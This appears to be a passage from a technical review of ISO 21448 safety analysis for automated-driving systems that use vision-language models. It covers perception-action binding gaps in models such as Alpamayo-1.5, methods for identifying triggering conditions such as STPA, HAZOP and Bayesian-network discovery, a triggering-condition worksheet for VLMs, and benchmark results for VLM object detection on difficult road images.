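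How long these errors last depends partly on the output format. A tracker needs positions to link an object from one frame to the next, and an answer such as "there is a van ahead" contains very little position information. A system that relies on such answers may lose the protection against short gaps in detection that the tracker provided in the MoSAFE example. If earlier answers remain in the prompt, the model may also keep reporting an object that does not exist.

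An error about an object's state is hard to catch because the object is really there. A radar that confirms a traffic light's position can't reveal that the model has its colour wrong. Motion is also a state, and current driving models often get it wrong. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) tested two NVIDIA models on recorded driving scenes with a stopped car inserted. Alpamayo 1.5's explanations described the car as stationary in 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2's did so in 24%. The most common action in Alpamayo 1.5's explanations was keeping its distance, which makes sense behind a moving car but not behind a stopped one.

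Answers can arrive late partly because the system takes time to explain its reasoning. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), long reasoning in words is too slow for real-time driving, so some systems use it only during training. The car then responds faster but produces no explanation to check while it drives.

Explicit refusals are mainly a problem with chatbots adapted for driving. The most similar failure in the ReactBench-AD tests was a formatting error. AutoVLA, another driving VLA, sometimes generated the wrong number of path tokens and so produced no valid path. This happened in at most 0.15% of scenes in any test condition, but the car would still need a fallback.

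Contradictions are far more common. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's explanation described a move to the left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5 followed its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is about chance, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The test may misjudge small manoeuvres, since a slight move to the right on a road that bends left can still end on the left. But the paths Alpamayo-1.5 described as going left and those it described as going right ended, at the median, one centimetre apart.

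AutoVLA's good agreement doesn't mean that its explanation determines the path. When Manalu and colleagues changed the decision in AutoVLA's text, the path usually moved less than when they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the text's meaning, but its largest response was only about a fifth as large as its response to blanking the cameras.

### When the model detects the obstacle and drives on

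In the hazard chain so far, the car fails to brake because the planner receives no information about the obstacle. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a failure further along the chain. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, a version of Alpamayo R1 with additional reinforcement learning, to find out why it drives into stationary obstacles, and considered three explanations. The obstacle might be absent from the model's internal representation of the images, the part that generates the path might be unable to produce a stop, or the information might be present but have too little influence on the path. They call the third a perception-action binding gap.

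To separate these explanations, they built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. They used six kinds of obstacle, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead. At the six main sites, 58.1% of the model's planned paths entered the space the obstacle occupied, and at six new sites 65.0% did.

A simple linear decoder trained on the model's internal image representation could tell whether an obstacle was present with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998. AUC is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle higher than a randomly chosen empty one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, planned paths ran into it. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most of these paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late.

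Those tests were open-loop, meaning they scored one plan on fixed input, so the model might have corrected itself as it got closer. Cercola and colleagues therefore had it drive in reconstructions of real recordings, where it could replan repeatedly. When they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five.

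An inserted car might look unnatural to the model. To rule out this rendering artefact, a second closed-loop test used a car that was already in the recording. In one run the car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had occupied in the recording. The model had to brake to avoid the stopped car in 24 of the 38 scenes. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the first run but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. There were no collisions when the car drove on.

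The planned motion seems to depend largely on the record of the car's own recent motion, which the model receives along with the images. Removing this record changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reasoning had even less effect. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of explanations calling for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance barely changed, increasing by 0.41 metres.

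The last experiment tested whether the model could produce a safe stop at all. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by refining random noise in small steps. At each step, Cercola and colleagues nudged the path away from any position beyond a safe stopping point, without changing the model's weights. Given the exact position and size of the obstacle, this guidance cut the share of paths entering it from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

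Guidance of this kind is not yet a practical fix, because a real car doesn't receive the exact position of every obstacle. A version that estimated the position from the model's own representation cut intrusion at the new sites from 65.0% to 11.7%, but its obstacle detector failed when transferred from CARLA to the reconstructed recordings. The model also takes 2.30 seconds to produce a plan, and a car at 15 m/s travels almost 35 metres in that time.

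The evidence for a binding gap is strong, but stronger in some tests than in others. A decoder can show that information about the obstacle is present, but not that the model uses it to recognise a hazard. When Cercola and colleagues retrained their decoder on the reconstructed recordings, it distinguished a car from an empty road more easily than a stopped car from a moving one. In the test with the recorded vehicle, the model may therefore have detected the car without registering that it had stopped, which would be a perception error rather than a binding gap. That explanation is less plausible for the sideways vehicle, because the model's own text nearly always called for a stop in that test.

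### Sudden obstacles in real scenes

ReactBench-AD adds evidence from more models and real camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which are built on video generators instead of language models. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes, at the point the car's front bumper would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, so poor visibility can't explain many of the failures.

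Each model planned one path for the original scene and another for the edited one. The researchers scored both plans against the inserted object to measure how much safer the plan becomes when the model receives images of that object. The table gives the increase in the share of safe plans, in percentage points, for objects two seconds away.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
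|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.26 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| DriveWAM | 0.09 | 2.08 | 5.61 |
| SimWAM | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.12 | 35.69 | 25.65 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.07 | 15.89 | 25.17 |

The Alpamayo figures come from NVIDIA's own driving data and the others from NAVSIM, so the gap between the two groups is only approximate. On NAVSIM, where the cameras and timing differ from those in their training, the Alpamayo models improved by 8 to 29 points.

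The two-second test is not extreme, because no car in the benchmark was going faster than 40 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 22 metres in two seconds and can stop within that distance by braking at less than 3 m/s². Even so, 62% of the plans were unsafe in the best result in the table, which was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian.

With pedestrians, both Alpamayo models' explanations usually mentioned the person and the need to slow or stop, but most paths didn't slow enough. Alpamayo 2 recognised standing pedestrians about as often as Alpamayo 1.5 but braked much less. These results are more direct evidence of a binding gap than the stopped-car results, where the models often got the car's state wrong. Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with an order to stop immediately raised the share of plans without a collision by 7 to 15 points, but more than half of the plans still ended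 in a collision.

Further training on ordinary driving can make a model react worse to hazards. Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8, while its safety gain for stationary cars fell from 10.39 points to 4.88 and then to 3.29. These gains were measured at speeds below 20 km/h with the stationary car two seconds away. SimWAM's gain also fell, from 6.13 to 4.14 points, while its benchmark score rose. A manufacturer that chose a version of either model by benchmark score alone would have picked the one that reacted least. Training may not be the only cause, because ReCogDrive's first drop coincided with a change in the part of the model that generates the path.

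Theodoridis and colleagues reduced the weakness by training only the path-generating part of ReCogDrive for just 276 steps, using scenes with obstacles in the path, scenes with the same objects beside it, and ordinary driving. Averaged over all objects and distances, the model's safety gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while its ordinary driving score fell by only 0.2. In tests with real stationary vehicles, where only the car's reported motion was changed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The image-processing part stayed frozen, so it must already have captured much of the necessary information. All these tests scored single plans, so they don't show how the retrained model would behave over several seconds of driving.

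### The limits of testing perception separately

With a conventional planner, the separate perception test in Clause 10 of ISO 21448 can support a claim about the whole vehicle. MoSAFE links the two by deriving from the planner and tracker how many missed detections the car can tolerate.

A VLA has no such connection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say their backward reasoning does not apply to systems made mainly of neural networks, because the stages exchange internal representations that people can't interpret or write specifications for. Decoding some of that information doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Cercola and colleagues, the decoder would have passed almost any perception test, yet more than half of the paths ran into the obstacle.

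Correct answers about a scene are also weak evidence of good driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and how its behaviour would change if the scene were different. The models' share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the error of their planned paths (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA, which had the most accurate paths, came seventh on the questions. Path error isn't a safety score either, because it measures distance from what a human driver did, mostly in ordinary traffic.

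A perception test of a VLA can still expose a failure and help engineers choose a remedy. If no decoder can find the obstacle in the model's representation, retraining the path generator is unlikely to help, and the engineers need better images or a better encoder. If a decoder can find the obstacle easily, as in Alpamayo-1.5, they should work on the path generator. But they can't count a good perception score as evidence that the vehicle is safe.

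That evidence has to come from the planned path. Testers can check whether the path changes enough when a hazard appears and everything else stays the same. The vehicle-level half of MoSAFE still applies, because an interruption of braking can be dangerous whatever system causes it.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured how stable Alpamayo R1's path is under image noise, using 15,968 combinations of driving clip and image disturbance. Such stability does not by itself show that perception is robust, because a path that hardly changes when the images get worse may also come from a planner that makes little use of them. The results for Alpamayo-1.5 make this explanation plausible for forward motion.

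Path measures can also mislead when used alone. When Cercola and colleagues fed another driving model, VaVAM, the same frame repeatedly, the share of its planned paths entering the obstacle fell to zero, but only because the paths had become too short to reach it. Testers therefore also need to check that the car makes normal progress on a clear road.

A carmaker can keep the separate tests meaningful by having the VLM only fill in a fixed-format record of obstacles and leaving the braking to a conventional planner. Engineers can then once again work backwards from a collision to a limit on missed reports. For the car at the start of this section, whose VLM answers twice a second, that limit would be one missed report.

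## Methods for finding triggering conditions

If two missed reports in a row can cause a collision, the carmaker needs to know which conditions produce them. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires analysts to look for these triggering conditions, and Annex B illustrates several ways to do so. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes two approaches. Analysts can start with a known limit of a component, such as a camera's field of view, and work out which situations would expose it, or start with a condition in the environment, such as fog, and work out how it would affect the system.

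ISO 21448 suggests many methods without prescribing one. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) selects ten of them as relevant to a conventional path planner and applies six, several of which led to the same triggering conditions. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), a master's thesis supervised jointly with Mercedes-Benz, concludes that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

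| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario factor list | The ODD and a catalogue of road, traffic and weather conditions | Conditions that might disturb the component |
| Ontology | A structured vocabulary of scenarios, insufficiencies and manoeuvres | Combinations of conditions, generated by software |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Each signal or function, and a set of guide words | Deviations, such as a late signal, that need a cause |
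| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Known hazards and a diagram of the control loops | Unsafe commands and the situations behind them |
| Cause tree | One hazardous event | Combinations of causes, sometimes with probabilities |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of components or functions | Failure modes ranked by risk |

### Factor lists and ontologies

Becker and colleagues studied a highway driving system that keeps its lane and changes lanes by itself. They compiled long lists of scenario variables. These covered regional features such as road type, local features such as tunnels, temporary conditions such as rain, and unusual events such as an animal in the road. The analysts then considered how each variable might mislead a component.

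They found ten triggering events for the camera. Nine concern what the camera can see, including covered lane markings, shadows, low contrast and objects outside the field of view. The tenth is difficulty distinguishing several objects that move close together at similar speeds. This approach applies to a VLM's camera with little change, since a VLM cannot report what the image does not show.

The same study treated the software separately. The seven events it lists for the lane-finding software include errors in detecting edges and in fitting straight lines to them, and skid marks that the software mistakes for lane lines. Only the skid marks would count as a triggering condition under the 2022 standard, because the others are errors that some condition has to trigger. The analysts could write this list because the software consisted of separate steps with known weaknesses. A VLM has no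 edge-detection step to examine.

Analysts can derive some triggering conditions from an algorithm that people can read, such as Conrad and Schildbach's planner. The planner looks six seconds ahead. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², an illustrative figure, it can stop within that time from at most 30 m/s (108 km/h). Above that speed, a stationary queue just beyond the planning horizon is a triggering condition if the car has no free lane to move into. Analysts have no comparable calculation for predicting which images a VLM will misread. Even for the planner, Conrad and Schildbach knew of no specific trigger for one failure, in which the software finds no path although one exists.

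Engineers can also combine listed conditions with driving tasks. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes the road environment in six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. It combines these layers with 21 driving behaviours, such as merging onto a highway or turning left across traffic, and each combination produces a family of test scenarios. No layer explicitly covers a VLM's prompt. The closest is the digital layer, which covers information such as the loading bay assigned to a truck.

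An ontology automates this kind of combination. Wan's links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a software tool uses the links to generate triggering conditions. The ontology is easy in principle to extend to a VLM, but the tool can combine only terms in its vocabulary. It will not generate a condition such as a badly worded prompt until an analyst has added prompts to that vocabulary.

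### Guide words and unsafe control actions

HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry, helps analysts identify deviations that existing lists don't include. They apply a fixed set of guide words to each signal, typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", along with "early" and "late". An NHTSA study of automated lane centring lists HAZOP, FMEA and STPA among its methods.

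For the output of a VLM, the HAZOP guide word "no" suggests a missed object, "as well as" suggests an invented one, and "other than" suggests a red light reported as green. The guide words are more productive for the inputs, where "part of" suggests a prompt that has lost its last sentence, "reverse" suggests camera frames in the wrong order, and "less" suggests an image with too few pixels. HAZOP works well for VLMs because the guide words don't depend on how a sensor works. However, it identifies only what could deviate, not what on the road would cause the deviation.

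System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem in which accidents can happen even when every component works. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, identify commands that would be unsafe, and then look for situations that could produce them. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) adds a final step in which analysts describe the triggering conditions.

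The analysts tried this on a driverless vehicle and the hazard of coming too close to a pedestrian. The car could create this hazard by failing to stop for someone in its lane or by leaving its lane towards someone nearby. They applied four guide words (not provided, wrongly provided, too early or too late, and too long or too short) to each command in the control diagram, which produced 14 unsafe control actions. For each action, they wrote scenarios for how it could arise, such as a particular sensor sending false data, and then looked for circumstances that could cause each scenario.

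Becker and colleagues made the search for unsafe actions more mechanical. They defined eight contexts for the command to adjust the car's position in its lane, based on whether the movement was towards the lane's centre and what other systems were commanding. Combining these contexts with six guide words gave the analysts 48 cases to judge for this one command. They then used a standard logic-reduction algorithm to merge overlapping results.

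*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) reproduces the STPA example from ISO 21448, in which a highway pilot fails to brake because it wrongly determines that no collision is imminent. The listed causes include a blocked sensor and a message delayed by a busy data connection. Graubohm and colleagues object that the example lists such causes without first describing the scenarios, so analysts may find only conditions linked to insufficiencies they already know. This shortcut would be especially harmful for a VLM, whose insufficiencies are mostly unknown. Graubohm and colleagues also point out that STPA does not identify the hazards it starts from. If analysts overlook a hazardous behaviour, they will miss every unsafe command that leads to it.

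Of the methods in the table, STPA probably applies best to VLM perception. An analyst can draw the software that writes the prompt, the software that resizes the images and the VLM as separate boxes, then apply the guide words to every arrow between them. This would reveal, for instance, that the car might enter a town while the VLM still has a prompt written for highways. The analysis can't extend inside the VLM, because nobody can draw its internal control loops.

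### Single causes and independent events

A cause tree is the standard's adaptation of a fault tree. Analysts put a hazardous event at the top and work down to its causes, which they join with OR if any one of them is enough and with AND if all of them are necessary. For two causes A and B joined by AND,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B once A has occurred. If the causes are independent, this is just P(A) × P(B), and fault trees normally assume that they are.

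Suppose engineers query a VLM twice about each image, using differently worded prompts, and each query misses 5% of obstacles. Both queries miss 0.25% of obstacles if the misses are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. Because both queries use the same image and model, the true rate may well be closer to 5%.

Adee identifies further assumptions that fit open roads poorly. A tree treats each event as either happening or not, but rain and light vary continuously. Fault trees also treat the link from cause to effect as certain, although the same light level may cause a missed detection on one occasion and not on another. Engineers have partial remedies, such as correction factors for dependent causes and gates that hold conditional probabilities. But estimating these values requires data, and a cause tree that relies on such data has little advantage over the statistical model described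 below.

A related weakness of FMEA is that it usually considers one failure at a time. Analysts list how each component can fail, rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. In Adee's example, a transistor failure in a power supply scores 8 × 6 × 10 = 480, which puts it high on the list for action. Considering failures separately works reasonably well for a transistor with a known failure rate, but a VLM may handle glare and small obstacles separately and still miss a small obstacle in glare.

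A single row for each cause can also hide differences between driving situations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that no single limit on image noise suited all the situations they tested with Alpamayo R1. The situations in which the model tolerated the most noise did not have the lowest share of severe deviations, so rating frequency separately for each situation would still not indicate severity. FMEA is still useful for the parts around the model, such as the camera, the resizing software and the program that reads the VLM's answer.

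### Finding missing conditions in recorded data

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the condition, or at least of the signal that it disturbs. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, instead look for evidence in recorded data that the list of conditions is incomplete. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect conditions to the things they affect. Each variable X has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it:

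P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The case study used four lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, mounted on a car's roof. The recordings came mostly from European highways, and a neural network detected objects in the data. The method has six steps.

1. Experts draw a network of the known conditions. This one came from an earlier paper, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*. In it, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something hides part of the object) and truncation (part of the object lies outside the sensor's view) affect whether the detector misses the object.
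2. Software fills in the probability tables by counting. If the detector missed 30 of 200 training objects with the same combination of conditions, the estimated probability of a miss is 15%.
3. For each object in a separate test set, the software looks up the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. It then calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable.
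4. The software flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values below 5%. In a scene with fewer than 20 objects, one clear anomaly is enough.
5. Experts examine the flagged scenes and decide whether chance or an unlisted condition is the better explanation.
6. The experts add a proposed condition to the network, and the software relearns the tables and repeats the test. If it flags fewer scenes, the new condition probably explains some of the misses. The experts make the final decision.

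The software flagged fewer than 4% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. For missed objects, the experts reviewed 62 scenes, attributed 29 to chance and saw possible new triggering conditions in 33. They noted traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 scenes each. Eight scenes contained labelling errors, which are flaws in the test data rather than conditions on the road. Five showed cars loaded on a trailer, a plausible trigger that the researchers could not test because the data had no label for it.

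Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of scenes flagged for missed objects by about 25%, and the experts accepted the addition. Adding vehicle activity, such as whether a car was parked or moving, raised the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Distinguishing highway from urban driving reduced the number by only 4%, which the experts called inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones.

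A simplified example shows how the test could work for a VLM. Suppose the network predicts 10 missed obstacles in 500 frames under the known conditions, and testers count 22. With a Poisson model, the usual choice for counts of rare and independent events, the probability of at least 22 misses is

P(N ≥ 22) = 1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ 10ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to 21, ≈ 0.0007

The excess of misses makes an unlisted condition likely, although wrong labels or a poor prediction could also explain it. (The method ranks individual outcomes instead of comparing totals.) Suppose the reviewers discover that 100 of the frames used a reworded prompt and that 14 of the 22 misses occurred in them. At the predicted rate of 2%, those frames should have contained 2 misses. The other 400 should have contained 8, and they did, so the reworded prompt accounts for the whole excess. The engineers would still have to confirm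 this with new frames, because they noticed the pattern in these ones.

The figure of 0.0007 also assumes that each miss is a separate event. If the VLM missed every one of these obstacles in two successive frames, there were only 11 events against an expected 5, and the probability of 11 or more is about 0.014. Engineers who check 1,000 groups of frames should also expect about 0.7 of them to show a probability of 0.0007 or lower by chance alone.

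The method suits a VLM because it requires no explanation of how the model works. But it can find only conditions that vary in the data. If every frame has the same prompt, the test cannot show that a different wording would have worked better. Engineers therefore have to vary the inputs deliberately and record the prompt, frame times, image size, sampling settings and model version with every answer. Even then, a condition that passes the test may not be the real cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density could be a proxy for a third factor they did not record.

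### A worksheet for a vision-language model

The worksheet below applies these methods to the function specified earlier, in which a VLM reports the nearest obstacle in the car's lane. The classical lists already cover the top three rows. The lists in the NHTSA study, for example, include headlight glare, blocked views and debris in the road. The analyst has to add the other six rows.

| Condition | In classical lists? | How it could lead to a missed obstacle | What to vary in a test |
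|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Yes | Headlights or low sun hide the obstacle's outline | Position and strength of the light |
| Occlusion | Yes | A parked van hides most of the obstacle | Share of the obstacle in view |
| Rare object | Yes | The model does not treat a mattress as an obstacle | Type of object, with size and place fixed |
| Prompt wording | No | The model takes "relevant obstacles" to exclude debris | Several wordings of the same request |
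| Frame order | No | Frames in the wrong order make an obstacle seem to move away | Order and spacing of the frames |
| Image resizing | No | A distant obstacle shrinks to a few pixels | Image size |
| Text visible in the scene | No | Words on a truck or sign influence the answer | The same scene with and without the text |
| Sampling randomness | No | The random draw produces "clear" in some runs | Repeated runs on the same input |
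| Model version | No | An update changes answers that had passed earlier tests | Old and new versions on the same images |

Classical lists include road signs as traffic controls that the car should obey, not as text that might change a description of the road.

Some of the added rows fit the definition of a triggering condition only loosely. ISO defines it as a specific condition of a scenario, which covers both glare and text on a truck. A fixed prompt, however, is the same in every scenario, so bad wording is an insufficiency of specification. The wording becomes part of the scenario only if the prompt changes during driving, for instance when software inserts a passenger's request. Similarly, a fixed image size is a design limit, and the triggering condition is the small, distant obstacle that exposes it. A new model version is not a triggering condition either, because it changes the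 system rather than the scenario.

Sampling randomness makes a yes or no from one run misleading, so the analyst also has to record how often a condition leads to a miss.

Keeping all nine rows in one worksheet is still sensible because they can interact. For example, a wording that works with large images may fail with small ones. Two settings per row give 512 combinations, which is a lot to test. Six well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once, although each combination still needs many images and repeated runs.

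The Clause 7 procedure therefore transfers to a VLM. Analysts can propose conditions, trace each one to a possible hazardous behaviour, test it and revise the list. However, they cannot assume that the list can be derived from sensor physics. Optics explains why glare hides a pedestrian and why a camera cannot see behind a van, so engineers have some reason to think that a list of optical problems covers the main triggering conditions. No such theory predicts which words in a prompt will make a VLM leave out a mattress. The assumption was already weak for conventional neural detectors, as the cars on trailers suggest, but a VLM has more inputs that sensor physics does not cover.

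### Vision-language models as analysts

Engineers can also have a language model propose rows for the worksheet. *SAFARI* (2026) provides an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment assisted by language models. The closest study for perception is *DriveSOTIF* (2025), in which Huang, Shi and colleagues trained VLMs to describe SOTIF risks in road images.

The dataset has 1,114 images, each with a caption and five questions, for a total of 5,570 question-answer pairs. The images come from PeSOTIF, an existing collection of scenes that are difficult for object detectors because of weather, light or unusual objects. Some questions have short answers, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Others ask for an explanation of the risk or a recommended action. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus generated the captions, questions and answers, and GPT-4.1 checked them. Human reviewers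 found errors in 3 to 4% of the 595 samples they examined.

Huang and colleagues used about 90% of the data to fine-tune open models with one to eight billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. To test the models, they measured accuracy on the short-answer questions and had GPT-4.1 score the longer answers from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the eight models.

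| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 55.7% | 63.5% | 3.84 | 4.30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 58.0% | 64.8% | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.1% | 64.5% | 4.79 | 4.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.1% | 60.1% | 4.76 | 4.61 |

The paper's headline gains, both relative, are 11.8% in accuracy and 12.0% in the score for longer answers. The accuracy gain matches the 2B model's rise of 6.8 percentage points, while the gain for longer answers matches the 1B model's higher score. The two models that began with the best scores for longer answers got slightly worse. After training, even the most accurate model answered more than a third of the short questions incorrectly.

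Huang and colleagues also tried the fine-tuned models on four real scenes. In two snowy scenes from Canada, the models identified hidden road markings, and in one of the scenes they also identified road workers who might be hard to see. In a night scene from China, the answer identified glare as a hazard that could hide vehicles or pedestrians and recommended slowing down. This was sensible advice, because an electric bicycle then crossed the median and collided with the car. In the last scene, a child lay hidden in a flattened box with only part of a foot showing. The human driver stopped in time, but the model mentioned boxes, a bicycle and a cluttered street, and not the child.

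These results show that a small VLM can learn to describe recognised risks. They provide little evidence that it can find another model's weak points, because Huang and colleagues did not compare its answers with scenes in which another perception system had failed. The training images also mainly show conditions already on the classical lists. An analyst who used such a model would probably get good suggestions about rain and glare, but few about frame order or image resizing.

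A more general objection to using one VLM to search for another's weaknesses is that the search may miss weaknesses that both models share. Many VLMs are trained on similar images and text and have similar image encoders. If neither model detects a foot sticking out of a box, the analyst's model will not propose the scene in which the car's model fails. DriveSOTIF's scoring has a similar problem. GPT-4.1 both checked the reference answers and graded the models, so an answer that repeats one of GPT-4.1's mistakes could get a good mark.

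The usual defence of using a VLM to propose triggering conditions is that its proposals are only candidates for testing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts an AI-generated scenario as a triggering condition only if running it in a simulator exposes a functional gap that violates a safety constraint. A poor suggestion then wastes a test run but does not become a false finding, provided the test result is checked against a source other than a similar VLM, such as human labels or the simulator's record of object positions.

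This reply addresses bad proposals but not missing ones. If neither the analyst nor the model proposes a condition, nobody tests for it, and the finished worksheet doesn't show whether it was left out because it is harmless or because it was overlooked. A VLM's suggestions can therefore justify adding rows to the worksheet, but they are weak evidence that it is complete.

A carmaker can check how far the analyst's VLM shares the blind spots of the car's VLM by withholding some triggering conditions already found in road tests. If the analyst's VLM proposes 30 out of 40, the carmaker can test the car's VLM under the other 10. If the car's VLM also performs worst under those 10, the two models probably share blind spots, and the carmaker needs proposals from people, road data or a very different kind of model.

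## Triggering conditions in the scene and the sensor

Optics explains some triggering conditions, such as glare and fog, but engineers still have to measure how much of each a particular VLM tolerates. Most measurements so far cover models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores matter less than what such tests can establish.

### Ten models on difficult images

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* covers the widest range of physical conditions. It uses all 1,126 frames of PeSOTIF, the dataset that supplied DriveSOTIF's images. PeSOTIF's environment subset contains rain, snow, particles such as fog and dust, and difficult light. The object subset contains common road users with an unusual appearance or posture, such as overturned cars, and uncommon objects such as animals and landslides.

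Ten general-purpose VLMs had to find every object from a list of 11 classes and return a box around each. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, and RT-DETRv4, a newer one, served as baselines. All the scores rely on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the reported box and the labelled box divided by the total area they cover.

- mAP50 (mean average precision) counts a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. It averages precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, over rising levels of recall, the share of labelled objects found, and then over the classes. Missed and invented objects both lower it.
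- mAR50 (mean average recall) is the recall at the same IoU, averaged over the classes. Invented objects do not affect it.
- mmAP50:95 repeats the mAP calculation at ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results, so it rewards tight boxes.

Over the whole dataset, Gemini 3 had the highest mAP50, at 0.695, and the highest mAR50. RT-DETRv4 drew slightly tighter boxes, with an mmAP50:95 of 0.420 against Gemini 3's 0.407. But Gemini 3 took more than 50 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 750 metres. The fastest VLMs, Claude 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao, took about five seconds.

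### Natural and artificial degradation

The VLMs did best on natural degradation, such as rain and direct sunlight. Gemini 3 reached an mAP50 of 0.717 in these conditions, against 0.422 for YOLOv5, and the leading VLMs exceeded YOLOv5's recall by more than 25%. But RT-DETRv4 came close to them, so most of this advantage is over an old detector rather than detectors in general.

The order changed under artificial degradation, which PeSOTIF calls "handcraft". YOLOv5 had a higher mAP50 than any VLM, although RT-DETRv4 and several VLMs found more of the objects than it did.

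The "Handcraft" subset includes both digitally added raindrops and real sprinklers, exhaust fumes, construction dust and full-beam headlights. A pedestrian hidden by oncoming headlights therefore falls in the subset where YOLOv5 scored best, while one hidden by low sun falls in the subset where Gemini 3 did, so a carmaker cannot conclude from these results that VLMs cope better with glare. Because "Handcraft" mixes real and synthetic conditions, the reversal in ranking is also a poor guide to how far synthetic test images can be trusted.

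On the object subset, Gemini 3 again had the highest mAP50 and mAR50, and RT-DETRv4 again drew marginally tighter boxes. The 11 classes cover only vehicles, people, signs, traffic lights and cones, so reporting an unlabelled object, such as a horse in the lane, does not improve a model's score. The test therefore measures how well the models find ordinary objects in unusual scenes, not whether a VLM's broad knowledge helps it detect unusual objects.

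### What the baselines learned from

YOLOv5 was trained mainly on BDD100K, a road-image dataset with 70,000 training frames, so its training suited the task. Its scores may still understate what it can do. They match the figures PeSOTIF reports for five merged YOLOv5 detectors. In PeSOTIF's tests of single detectors, boxes with a confidence below 0.25 were discarded. If the same cut-off applied to the merged detectors, lowering it would have found more objects but also produced more false boxes. That might be the better setting for a component whose worst error is a missed pedestrian.

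RT-DETRv4 is harder to judge because the comparison does not state its training data. In *RT-DETRv4*, Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the published versions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. COCO has no class for traffic cones or riders, and its only traffic sign is the stop sign. A detector limited to COCO's classes would score close to zero on three of PeSOTIF's 11 classes. To average 0.420 over all 11, it would need about 0.58 on the other eight, slightly more than the largest version's 0.570 on COCO itself. That seems too high for such difficult images. More probably, someone retrained the detector or left the missing classes out of the average, and either choice would affect the comparison with Gemini 3.

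During training, Liao and colleagues also aligned RT-DETRv4's internal features with those of a large vision model trained on broad data. The detector therefore benefits indirectly from the kind of training that is supposed to distinguish a VLM.

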